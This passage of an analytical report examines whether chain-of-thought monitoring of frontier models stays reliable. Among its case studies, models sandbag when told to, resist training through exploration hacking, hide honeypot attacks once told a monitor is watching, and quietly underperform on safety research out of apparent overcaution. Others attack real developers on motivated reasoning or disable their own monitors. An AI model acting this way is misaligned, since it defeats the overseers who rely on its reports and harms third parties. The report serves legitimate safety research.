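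Length might explain part of the conflict. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason for longer. With the 95% chance per 100 tokens used in the earlier illustration, an extra 4,500 tokens would cut the score tenfold even if the model's control were unchanged. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Astra's rise also appeared among CoTs of similar length.

The rewarded tasks may also differ. Solving mathematics problems with checkable answers gives a model no practice in following instructions about how it writes, while working with people, tools and other agents gives it plenty. What it learns from that work may carry over to its CoT, which fits Pachocki's remark about the blurred boundary. If so, "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category for a forecast, because two developers could use the same amount of computing power on it and change controllability in opposite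 directions.

OpenAI prefers an explanation based on ability. It found that controllability rose along with what models can do without a CoT. A small model may need every word of its reasoning to solve a problem, so an instruction about wording interferes. A model that could solve the problem without a CoT can word its reasoning as instructed. On this account, the fall in controllability in the small model and the rise in Astra don't conflict, because Astra depended less on what it wrote. But the correlation covers only a few generations of models, and almost everything about those models improved over the same period.

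*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that something besides general capability must have changed, because the decline was much larger than earlier trends implied. The post lists several possible causes, including indirect pressure on the CoT and pretraining text that describes how AI companies monitor their models. It also calls OpenAI's explanation, that the decline comes from capability itself, the worst case. A developer could fix a faulty training method, but would have to give up capability to undo a decline caused by it.

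The argument from trends is weaker than it looks, because the trends were short and, as Astra's controllability showed, the conclusion depends on the scale used. Training the same base model with and without each suspected cause would settle the matter, but neither side has published that experiment. Pachocki and colleagues have made a start by separating the effects on the two proxies. OpenAI is also investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs. Doing so without making the model less capable would be good evidence against the worst case.

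Researchers comparing such results also have to check what each one measured. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, for example, measures controllability by how much less often a model writes the word "determine" when told to avoid it. This test is convenient for experiments that vary training settings, but a change in its result may not match a change in OpenAI's broader score.

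### Recurrent depth

In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, also known as a looped transformer. Such a model passes each token through some or all of its layers several times before it writes the next token. This lets a model do more reasoning before it has to write anything, as Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025.

The report alarmed safety researchers. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki replied that CoT monitoring could become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* also quotes him as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

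Ouro-2.6B, a small open model, shows why that factor matters. It has 48 layers and runs through them four times, so each token passes through 192 layers in sequence. Doubling the loops would raise that to 384. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens and reads them back, it can chain together up to 192,000 layers of computation. Even with twice the loops, then, long reasoning would still get far more sequential computation from the CoT than from a single pass. With a hundred times as many loops, each token would pass through 19,200 layers, and the model could depend much less on its CoT.

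Some of the critics changed their minds when they learned how limited the technique was. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had thought since the first report that the amount of hidden reasoning was limited, worried most that developers would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely without words. Pachocki's statement doesn't remove that concern, which is about later models.

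OpenAI's denials also differ in what they cover. In the Astra system card, the company is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the rise in *controllability*. This is compatible with the lifecycle study's finding that some architectural changes improve reasoning *without a CoT*. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, made a broader claim, attributing the overall fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and not to architecture. The evidence so far supports the system card's claim better than Korbak's. It does not establish how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's much longer no-CoT time horizon, because nobody knows how fast that horizon grows with depth.

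Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of looping alone. They used Ouro models, which can run with different numbers of loops without retraining, and compared the same model at four, six and eight loops. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a user's guess at the answer, and a monitor checked the CoT for a statement that the model had relied on the guess.

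Their score uses the same arithmetic as Bürger and colleagues' study of thyroid diagnoses. If the guess raises the rate of correct answers from 40% to 80%, it must account for at least half of the correct answers. A monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers therefore scores 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

In the standard setting, average monitorability barely changed with the number of loops. When the prompt told the model to conceal what had influenced it, the smaller Ouro model became much harder to monitor on three of the eight tasks:

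| Ouro-1.4B, told to conceal the influence | 4 loops (default) | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Wang and colleagues checked whether the deeper models were failing more often or writing less, but neither fully explained the declines. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, though the two types also differed in training data and methods.

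These models are tiny compared with Astra and come from one family, and the logic task has only 50 questions. Running a model at twice its default number of loops may also differ from training it with that many from the start. Even so, the pattern makes it harder to rely on old results. A developer that added loops and repeated only the ordinary monitorability tests might have found nothing wrong, even though the model had become better at hiding an influence when told to.

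### Which changes should void an earlier result

An earlier test result is void if something has since changed that could have kept the score low, and nobody has measured how much difference the change made. This does not mean that the new model evades its monitors, only that the old score is no longer a reason to think it doesn't. Different changes affect different results:

| Change since the test | Results that no longer hold |
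|---|---|
| A reward or penalty that depended on the CoT, even by accident | Any result from a monitor that reads the CoT |
| A new base model with lower perplexity, or more computation before each token | Claims that a harmful task requires written reasoning, and evasion rates that depended on this |
| Much more reinforcement learning, or new kinds of task in it | Controllability scores, and evasion rates from tests that told the model to hide |
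| Fine-tuning on model-generated reasoning, or on instructions about the CoT | The same |
| A reward for brevity | Results for the older, longer CoTs, unless the developer can make the new model write as much |
| New safety training on outputs alone | Results from CoT-only monitors, until a smaller repeat test shows no change |

The last row is the most debatable, because developers constantly adjust their safety training and can't repeat every test each time. The experiments on output training show that spillover can happen, not that it usually does, so a smaller test is a reasonable compromise. A smaller test isn't enough for the first row, because training against a CoT can make a monitor's results look better just as they stop being reliable.

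The amount of training is a poor guide to whether it matters. METR's 240 examples would not appear in a list of a developer's largest training runs, but they tripled the odds that a model would obey instructions about its CoT. What the new training rewarded or demonstrated is a better guide.

Results for action-only monitors remain valid under more of these changes because those monitors don't use the CoT. The results can still become outdated, because a more capable model may take less conspicuous actions.

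A developer could save work by measuring the two proxies after each change and repeating the full evasion test only if one of them had risen. A clear rise is a good reason to discard the old result, but the absence of a rise is weaker evidence that the result still holds, because neither proxy detects euphemism or a CoT that training has made look innocent to one particular monitor.

OpenAI can apply such rules. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and it can compare those results with its record of what it changed. An outside tester usually sees only the finished model. Unless the developer discloses what has changed since the last test, the tester can't know which earlier results still apply.

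## Models that may underperform on the test itself

A test result can mislead even if the model hasn't changed since the test. A published evasion rate usually rests on the assumption that the model tried to evade. A model that can hide a side task but lets the monitor catch it, which is a form of sandbagging, gets the same score as a model that can't hide anything. Sandbagging is fairly easy when the test instructs the model to evade, because an instruction to hide something from a monitor is a strong clue that it's a test, and the model only has to be careless to fail.

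### Three explanations for a low score

Suppose a developer about to test a new model thinks there is a 50% chance that it can't evade the monitor, a 45% chance that it can and will try when told to, and a 5% chance that it can but will withhold the ability. A model that can't evade the monitor scores low 95% of the time and scores high by luck the other 5%. A model that can and tries scores low 5% of the time, and one that withholds the ability always scores low.

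By Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of a low score, then divides each product by their sum, which is 0.475 + 0.0225 + 0.05 = 0.5475.

| The model is | Before the test | Chance of a low score | After one low score | After two low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to evade | 50% | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| Able and trying | 45% | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
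| Able and withholding | 5% | 100% | 9% | 10% |

The low score is good evidence that the model is unable to evade, but it also nearly doubles the probability that the model is withholding. One in ten able models would be withholding overall, but among able models that score low, the share is about seven in ten. If the developer concludes that the model is unable to evade and is wrong, the most likely reason is that the model was withholding.

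Repeating the test rules out nearly all the able models that try, because they would have to be unlucky every time, but it doesn't rule out the ones that withhold. In this example, a very long series of low scores would eventually suggest withholding, since an unable model should get lucky about one time in twenty. After 45 low scores in a row, withholding would be as likely as inability. But a model that withholds skilfully would also fake the occasional lucky success. Inability would then remain ten times as likely as withholding however often the developer repeated the test, and the probability of withholding would settle at about 9%.

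That 9% depends largely on the developer's starting guess. If the developer had started at 1% for withholding and 49% for trying, the result after one low score would be 2%. Starting at 20% and 30% would give 29%. The starting guess has to come from outside the test, from evidence about how the model behaves when nobody tells it to underperform. There is a little such evidence for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report that the model did worse on safety research without being told to, though an OpenAI researcher found no evidence that this was strategic.

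This removes much of the appeal of an inability argument, which was that a developer didn't have to consider the model's intentions. The evidence for inability is a low score, and to trust that score, the developer has to judge whether the model would deliberately underperform.

The same doubt affects some of the most reassuring results. In OpenAI's hidden mathematics test, a model that could conceal its working but chose not to would have been caught every time, just as Astra was. But Astra did solve the problems, so it would have had to follow the instruction to solve them while secretly disobeying the instruction to conceal its working. That is possible, but it is a more specific kind of withholding than doing badly on the whole task.

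Ordinary capability tests raise the same question. When GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests, Mowshowitz mentioned sandbagging, though more out of general concern than because of those scores. A slightly lower score has many innocent explanations, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which one is right.

### What happened when OpenAI told Astra to underperform

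If monitors could recognise sandbagging, a developer could check whether a low score was genuine. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra and Sol to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, and 50 coding tasks from an internal benchmark, with three attempts at each.

OpenAI tested the models under four conditions. In the control condition, the models received the ordinary task. In the other three, OpenAI told them to underperform and either didn't mention a monitor, said that their reasoning was monitored, or explicitly told them to avoid detection. Both models complied on WMDP, where accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then measured recall on the questions that a model answered correctly in the control condition but incorrectly when told to underperform.

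One monitor read only the CoT and looked specifically for signs of sandbagging. Simply mentioning the monitor made little difference to how often it caught Astra. But when the instructions told the models to avoid detection, the monitor still caught Sol nearly 100% of the time on WMDP and caught Astra less than 11% of the time. On the coding tasks, its recall for Astra fell to zero. (Sol offers no comparison there, because it did not underperform on those tasks even when told to.)

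A chain of thought with no sign of sandbagging was good evidence that a wrong answer from Sol was an honest mistake, at least on questions like these, but it is much weaker evidence for Astra. The model's actions can't supply the missing evidence, because a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

An 11% recall is slightly better than it sounds, because a developer judges a whole test and not a single question. The fall in accuracy corresponds to about 64 of the 400 questions, so a monitor with 11% recall would flag about seven of them. If the monitor almost never flagged honest mistakes, seven flags would be enough to alert the developer. But with a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would also flag about seven of the other 336 questions, and the developer would struggle to tell a sandbagging model from an honest one. On the coding tasks, recall was zero, so combining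 results across questions would not help.

OpenAI also tried the first layer of its production monitor, which had access to the full run. On WMDP, it caught almost nothing from either model in any condition. The specialised monitor found evidence in nearly all of Sol's chains of thought, so the production monitor missed evidence that was available to it, probably because it was not checking for sandbagging. A developer could fix that by adding a dedicated check. On the coding tasks, the same layer caught Astra less than half the time even when Astra was not instructed to avoid detection, and its recall fell to 2.1% when Astra was. Because of these results, OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch covert sandbagging.

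A drop of 16 points could be enough to change a safety decision. On TroubleshootingBench, another test OpenAI ran on Astra, which covers practical laboratory biology, OpenAI's threshold was 36.4% and Astra scored 48.4%. Sixteen points less would have put it below the threshold. (It would still have been above under OpenAI's more cautious scoring, which counts refusals as successes.)

These results concern models' ability to underperform, not their propensity to do so. But ability matters most at this point when interpreting a low evasion score, because it determines whether a developer would notice the underperformance.

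### Whether a model can manipulate its monitorability score

A model might also manipulate OpenAI's ordinary monitorability tests. If it could make its reasoning more revealing whenever it recognised a test, the developer would overrate the monitor. OpenAI tested for this with coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. It asked Astra and Sol to be either more or less monitorable, ran each problem ten times, and measured how often a CoT monitor caught the cheating.

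Sol's results were about the same whatever the instructions. Astra became harder to monitor when asked to, but asking it to be more monitorable did not make it easier to monitor. A second AI model compared pairs of Astra's chains of thought and also judged the cheating to be less visible when Astra was told to be less monitorable.

Astra seemed unable to make itself look more monitorable than it is. This is some evidence against one kind of manipulation, in which a model makes itself easier to monitor during tests than in real use. It is no evidence against a second kind, in which a model behaves normally in tests and makes itself harder to monitor in use, and Astra has shown the ability this requires. Both would lead a developer to overestimate how well monitoring works in use. Suppose a monitor normally catches 80% of a model's cheating. If the model could raise this to 95% during tests,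 the developer would overestimate the monitor's catch rate by 15 percentage points. If it behaved normally in tests but lowered the rate to 50% in use, the overestimate would be 30 points.

Even the evidence against the first kind is limited, because it comes from another failure at an instructed task. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* also raises the possibility that Astra was already making its reasoning more monitorable. The paper that introduced the tests was published before Astra's training cutoff and describes monitorability as a good thing, so Astra may have learned to make its reasoning more monitorable. If so, an instruction to do this would have had little further effect. The post calls this speculative, and nobody has tested it.

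### Looking for sandbaggers without knowing which they are

OpenAI knew when Astra was sandbagging because it had told the model to do so. A developer who sees a low score without knowing whether the model is sandbagging has a harder problem. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using a contest between two teams from AISI and its partners.

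The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. These two, Cedar and Oak, showed their full ability only if the input contained a password, and otherwise performed like a weaker model. The password let the researchers confirm that the models had the ability. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd, harmless behaviors as distractions. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, without knowing how the red team had made them.

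In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one model in five correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the innocent models was sandbagging, and it judged only Cedar fit to deploy.

The blue team wrongly suspected one innocent model, Yew. Yew was a copy of a small model that the team had as a trusted reference, padded to appear much larger. The team expected more from a model of that size and read its ordinary failures as suspicious. Prompting did not help either, because some prompts unrelated to the task improved innocent models as much as they improved the sandbaggers, and each model responded to different prompts.

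The blue team had done better in an easier practice round, where it caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no innocent models. One of those sandbaggers had been trained on examples produced under instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously intentional errors. Results for models that are only following instructions to do badly may therefore make detection look easier than it would be for a model with a well-practised habit of underperforming.

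The blue team also used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to try to tell honesty from deception. The probes were right about Cedar across many tasks, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on the result. This caution was understandable, because the distracting habits set off false alarms in an innocent model, and the probes were no use on Oak. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), other research has also found that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

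Another method adds random noise to a model's weights. The noise makes an ordinary model worse, but a sandbagging model may improve at first if the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that this often happened. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after the game, they found only a faint effect. They divided each model's best accuracy under noise by its accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were not, compared with about 2 for models prompted to sandbag. The difference between 1.09 and 1.04 is too small for a developer to judge whether a model is sandbagging.

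### Training the hidden ability back out

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It took one example of a stronger model solving a test problem, fine-tuned the suspect model on it, and checked whether the score rose on the rest of the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team caught it underperforming. The team ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking challenges, where later analysis showed a gain of about 35 percentage points. In the end, two of the team's five classifications were correct.

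Training on one demonstration brought out the full hidden ability of both sandbaggers on the tasks where they withheld it, but it was a poor way to detect sandbagging because training sometimes helped innocent models too. One innocent model gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Oak gained far more from training than the 13 points its password unlocked, so the training must have improved its performance beyond undoing the sandbagging.

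The earlier example shows how much such training could add. After one low score, the developer put the chance that the model was unable to do the task at 87%, and the chance that it was able but holding back at 9%. Suppose fine-tuning on a demonstration raises the scores of 90% of able models, whether or not they were trying before, and of 10% of unable models by teaching them something new.

| After fine-tuning, the score | Model was unable | Able and trying | Able and withholding |
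|---|---|---|---|
| Stays low (79% of cases) | 98% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Rises (21% of cases) | 42% | 18% | 40% |

If the score stays low after the training, the chance that the model is withholding falls from 9% to about 1%, a reduction that no number of repeated tests could achieve. If the score rises, the developer still can't tell whether the model was sandbagging or learned the ability from one example. The difference hardly matters for a forecast, because in either case it would be rash to assume that a successor will lack the ability. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that, in the short term, developers train away any possible sandbagging instead of relying on being able to detect it.

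The 90% in this example is a guess, and it may be too high for a model that withholds deliberately. The researchers had trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform under certain conditions, so their underperformance required no decision. A model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal might resist training, or it might perform well whenever it detected signs of training and still underperform elsewhere. Cedar and Oak also came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers.

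*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* found that fine-tuning could restore the performance of models that had been prompted to sandbag. It worked by making the models worse at following the prompt in general, not by making them averse to sandbagging. The same fine-tuning may therefore not work on a model that underperforms for its own reasons, since that model isn't following a prompt to sandbag.

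The demonstration also has to come from the right task. Training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking scores, and training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover any performance. A model that withheld its ability only in evasion tests would probably behave like Oak, so the developer would need to fine-tune it on an example of successful evasion rather than on ordinary coding work.

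Such examples are scarcest where developers most need them. Astra has produced many successes against monitors that read only the CoT, and a later model could learn from these. It has produced almost none against monitors that see everything, and developers now depend on that near-zero rate. A weaker monitor, or a model trained to evade, might supply examples, but these may not help much against a stronger monitor. If a reasoning model learns to imitate another model's reasoning, this may also disrupt its own reasoning and lower its score for reasons unrelated to sandbagging.

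### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations, because the developer only has to recognise success. But it works only if the model succeeds often enough for training to reinforce that success. If a model succeeds in one attempt in a thousand and training samples eight attempts at each problem, more than 99% of those groups of eight will contain no success to reinforce. A model could therefore keep an ability hidden by hardly ever using it during training, which researchers call *exploration hacking*.

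In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could work. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to write faulty code when it saw a sign that the task came from a safety test. Its code passed about 65% of checks without the sign and about 20% with it. They then rewarded it for correct code. The version trained most thoroughly to underperform still scored low on the marked tasks and normally on the others. A more lightly trained version recovered to two or three times its starting score.

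An evasion rate that stays low through serious training is therefore strong evidence only if the model isn't resisting the training. In the worked example, if a withholding model could resist four times in five, a rate that stayed low would leave the probability of withholding almost unchanged, at 8.5%.

Jang and colleagues also report several results that favour the developer. Models that were only prompted to underperform lost most of their resistance within about 150 training steps. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations from a smaller model restored the hidden ability even in the most resistant model, after about 100 steps on the coding tasks. Adding noise exposed the sandbagging here, and so did monitors, including one that saw only the code and a short explanation of it. Jang and colleagues call this encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming. Astra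 mostly did not hide its sandbagging, even when told to.

The methods that recover hidden ability need access that outside testers seldom have. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes ways to unlock a sandbagging model by altering its internal activity, and notes that anyone with enough access to do this could already fine-tune the model. A tester who can only send prompts and read replies has roughly the methods that failed in the first phase of the auditing game. If such a tester finds a low evasion rate, the most useful next step is to ask the developer to fine-tune the model on successful evasions and let the tester rerun the test.

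## Evasion that nobody asked for

When testers order a model to evade its monitor, they supply three things the model would otherwise have to come up with itself: a forbidden task, knowledge of the monitor, and a reason to hide. Testers can remove these one at a time. The fewer they supply, the more any evasion reveals about what the model tends to do, not just what it can do.

### What the order to evade changes

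An order to evade can make a test overstate the risk, because it supplies the motive. Suppose a model gets past the monitor in 40% of runs when told to, but in use would try this in only one task out of 10,000. Its evasion rate in use would be 0.004%. (For a developer whose agents handle a million tasks a day, that is still 40 a day.)

Ordering a model to hide something can also make a test understate the risk. The model may refuse or make little effort, while a model acting for its own reasons would do neither. Even a model that tries to obey often fails to keep the secret out of its reasoning. A model that thinks a harmful act is allowed, or never considers the question, has no secret to keep, so its CoT can look innocent without any skill at hiding.

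Unprompted evasion seems to be common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking challenges in which each model had to find a hidden piece of text without going outside a defined scope. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every model in the analysis tried to at least some of the time. Often the CoT contained no reasoning about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning before the action that broke the rules. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

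AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how much they cheat, and concludes that training methods have a large influence. Models' inclination to cheat is therefore harder to forecast than their ability to control their CoT, which rose with each release OpenAI compared.

### One honeypot, four sets of instructions

One experiment with GPT-6 Astra covers most of the range from a full order to no order. OpenAI took very hard problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking challenges, and planted a second target in the test infrastructure. This planted target, or *honeypot*, was easier to break into than the assigned one, but a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often it fails at the assigned problem. OpenAI ran the experiment in an isolated environment with the usual cyber safeguards off.

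Without being told to attack, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never attacked it unprompted, so OpenAI had to instruct it to attack to test whether it would hide the attack. OpenAI then measured how many successful attacks each monitor caught.

| What OpenAI told Astra | CoT-only monitor | Full-context monitor |
|---|---|---|
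| Only to solve the assigned problem | No attacks to catch | No attacks to catch |
| To attack the honeypot | Caught 100% | Caught 100% |
| To attack it, and that a monitor was reading the CoT | Caught substantially fewer | Caught 100% |
| To attack it and hide this from the monitor | Caught fewer still | Caught 100% |

The third row is the important one because nobody had asked Astra to hide anything, yet knowing about the monitor made it write far less. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts had no CoT at all, so a better CoT monitor would not help with those. If 30% of successful attacks had an empty CoT, a monitor that reads only the CoT could catch at most 70% of them.

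OpenAI interprets this as a propensity to evade. The comparison shows that the message about the monitor caused the change, because the task was otherwise the same, but it doesn't show why the message had that effect. Astra already had orders to do something improper, and it may have taken the mention of a monitor as a hint that its instructor wanted discretion. A model attacking on its own initiative wouldn't be following an instructor's wishes, though it might have a stronger reason to hide.

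The same knowledge had no such effect in OpenAI's sandbagging test, and it is unclear why. One possible reason is that the honeypot message gave Astra more detail about the monitor. Another is that Astra may do more of the work through tool calls when it breaks into a system than when it answers a question. A developer who had run only the sandbagging test would have concluded that Astra doesn't react to being monitored.

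Models can sometimes work out that they are being monitored even when developers don't tell them. *Noticing the Watcher* tested this with agents that had a concealed side task over a series of episodes. The researchers told the agents that their reasoning was private, but a hidden monitor read it and blocked suspicious episodes. From the blocking alone, the most capable models became confident in up to 19% of episodes that something was reading their thoughts. More capable models worked this out more often. A few models then resolved to stop writing about the side task, but all of them reasoned openly about it in the next episode.

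This is reassuring about those models. But poor control over their own reasoning stopped them, and that control improved sharply between GPT-5.5 and Astra.

### Poor work on safety research

In August 2026, some OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety and alignment tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, one of them was using it to evaluate sabotage by models, and the project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model. Nobody had told Astra to underperform or to hide anything.

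OpenAI published its findings on 4 November under the name *covert underperformance*. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that in most of the sessions the CoT "did not contain an obvious decision to underperform". OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment either.

To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. One task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items in a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research and about 16% otherwise. Sol showed essentially no difference.

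OpenAI then removed runs from the comparison step by step, according to what Astra had written:

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Stated decisions to withhold help, which a CoT monitor would look for, account for only 0.3 of the 6 points. Runs in which Astra only voiced a doubt account for almost 4, so the CoT did contain a clue, but a weak one. In OpenAI's internal use, Astra expressed ethical doubt in 7.9% of its CoTs on safety-related tasks, and it explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests. Flagging every doubt would produce about 30 times as many flags as flagging only stated decisions, and many would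 be for tasks on which Astra then did its best.

The last step in the table removes the runs in which Astra voices doubts. Astra may voice them mostly on the most sensitive tasks, so this step may change the mix of tasks as well as the mix of attitudes. The doubts occur alongside poor work, but this comparison can't show that they cause it.

OpenAI's favoured explanation is excessive caution. When it added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, from almost nothing to 6 points. In some tests, one of the graders OpenAI used in training scored quiet underperformance higher than either refusing openly or doing the work in full. OpenAI has not established that this grader was the cause. If it was, Astra learned to underperform quietly because doing so scored higher, much as a model can learn to hide cheating when a CoT monitor penalises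 it.

Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" in September that Astra was sabotaging itself on safety tasks. By November he thought the simpler explanation was that the model finds these tasks sketchy but doesn't want to refuse outright. Responding to a similar defence, the researcher Neel Nanda said an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help.

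IT之家 reports that OpenAI also searched Astra's reasoning at scale and found no evidence that it was concealing its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research. But the decision to underperform was usually missing from that same written reasoning. OpenAI accepts that it can't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

Caution is still the more likely explanation, since it accounts for the effect of the extra instruction. But the motive makes little difference when predicting how well monitors will work. The monitors missed the behaviour, and OpenAI learned of it because its researchers noticed that their projects were going badly. AISI's pre-release test, which looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research, did not reveal it either. The test found no sabotage by Astra and very few refusals, but a model that quietly does less than it could may not register as either.

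### Attacks that the reasoning excused

More serious cases come from hacking tests that reached the real internet. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 such tests and later found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and most were part of one sustained line of activity. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

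AISI later replayed the case, as described in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI gave the model a summary of the model's work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When AISI asked separately whether going ahead would be harmful, the model agreed that it would, then attacked anyway.

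In its CoT, Mythos 5 justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated. Honest mistakes should have gone both ways, but it never wrongly concluded that a simulated target was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes one trace in which the agent decides that the code-hosting site is probably real, then apparently treats the developers there as part of the exercise. AISI calls this motivated reasoning.

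Such reasoning is a problem for a CoT monitor because it contains an argument that the action is harmless, which may lead the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic found this when it ran new CoT-based monitors on the transcripts of four past incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during misconfigured tests. The monitors caught three of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

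Anthropic at first believed the model too, reporting in July that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. It has since withdrawn that claim, after reading the CoTs more closely, analysing the models' internal activity and running experiments on the transcripts. In one experiment, it replayed the Mythos 5 run with increasingly strong signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. If its stated belief had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks sooner. In another experiment, fresh copies of the model saw the same tool results without the earlier context and were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

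Who a model thinks will see its answer can affect what it admits, even when it has no forbidden task. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about possible harm, the model was more willing to admit it if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in any of the four incidents. A stress test would still count the Mythos 5 run as evasion of the CoT monitor, because the model misbehaved and the monitor did not flag it. Tests that instruct a model to evade the monitor measure how well it can keep a plan out of its CoT, and the Mythos 5 run did not require that skill.

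It is still uncertain how common this is. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a replay from one point in AISI's transcript, in which Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. AISI did find similar unsanctioned actions by Astra and other models in simulated scenarios, but all of these scenarios were hacking tests, in which the model is told to attack something.

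AISI also warns that reading the CoT can't by itself establish what drove a model's actions. Investigators can still check it for warning signs, as OpenAI did after another intrusion in July. OpenAI reports that several of its models had communicated through unauthorised channels during hacking tests, gained internet access and entered systems belonging to others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later read reasoning from the honeypot test, which uses similar problems, to see how often a model thought about contacting other agents. Sol speculated about this in 43% of a sample of runs, and Astra considered it in under 4%.

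For Sol, 43% is probably a fair measure of how often the idea came up. Astra's figure is harder to interpret, because a model that writes less will also write down fewer bad ideas. Astra's actions give some independent support for its figure, since it arguably tried to make contact in only 0.2% of runs.

Cases closer to deliberate evasion came in October, when OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company could not yet tell whether the agents tended to evade monitoring or had followed instructions overzealously.

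### Models that think about the test

In an uninstructed test, the tester wants the model to behave as it would in use, without knowing that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at its highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest effort. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo declined to treat low rates like this as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often knew it was being tested and because testing lasted only three days.

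Awareness doesn't have to change behaviour, so OpenAI also measures two narrower things. *Verbalised metagaming* is reasoning in the CoT about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. *Oversight gaming* is the special case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. For example, a model might pass a honeypot test because it spotted the trap, which doesn't show that it would respect the same boundary in real use.

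Astra scored higher than Sol on these measures in some tests and lower in others. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, makes the judgement by reading the CoT, and OpenAI notes that this can't establish what caused the behaviour. OpenAI also warns that reasoning about graders may not stay readable in the CoT. A rise in the measure is therefore informative, but a fall could mean either that the model thinks less about its graders or that it has stopped writing about them.

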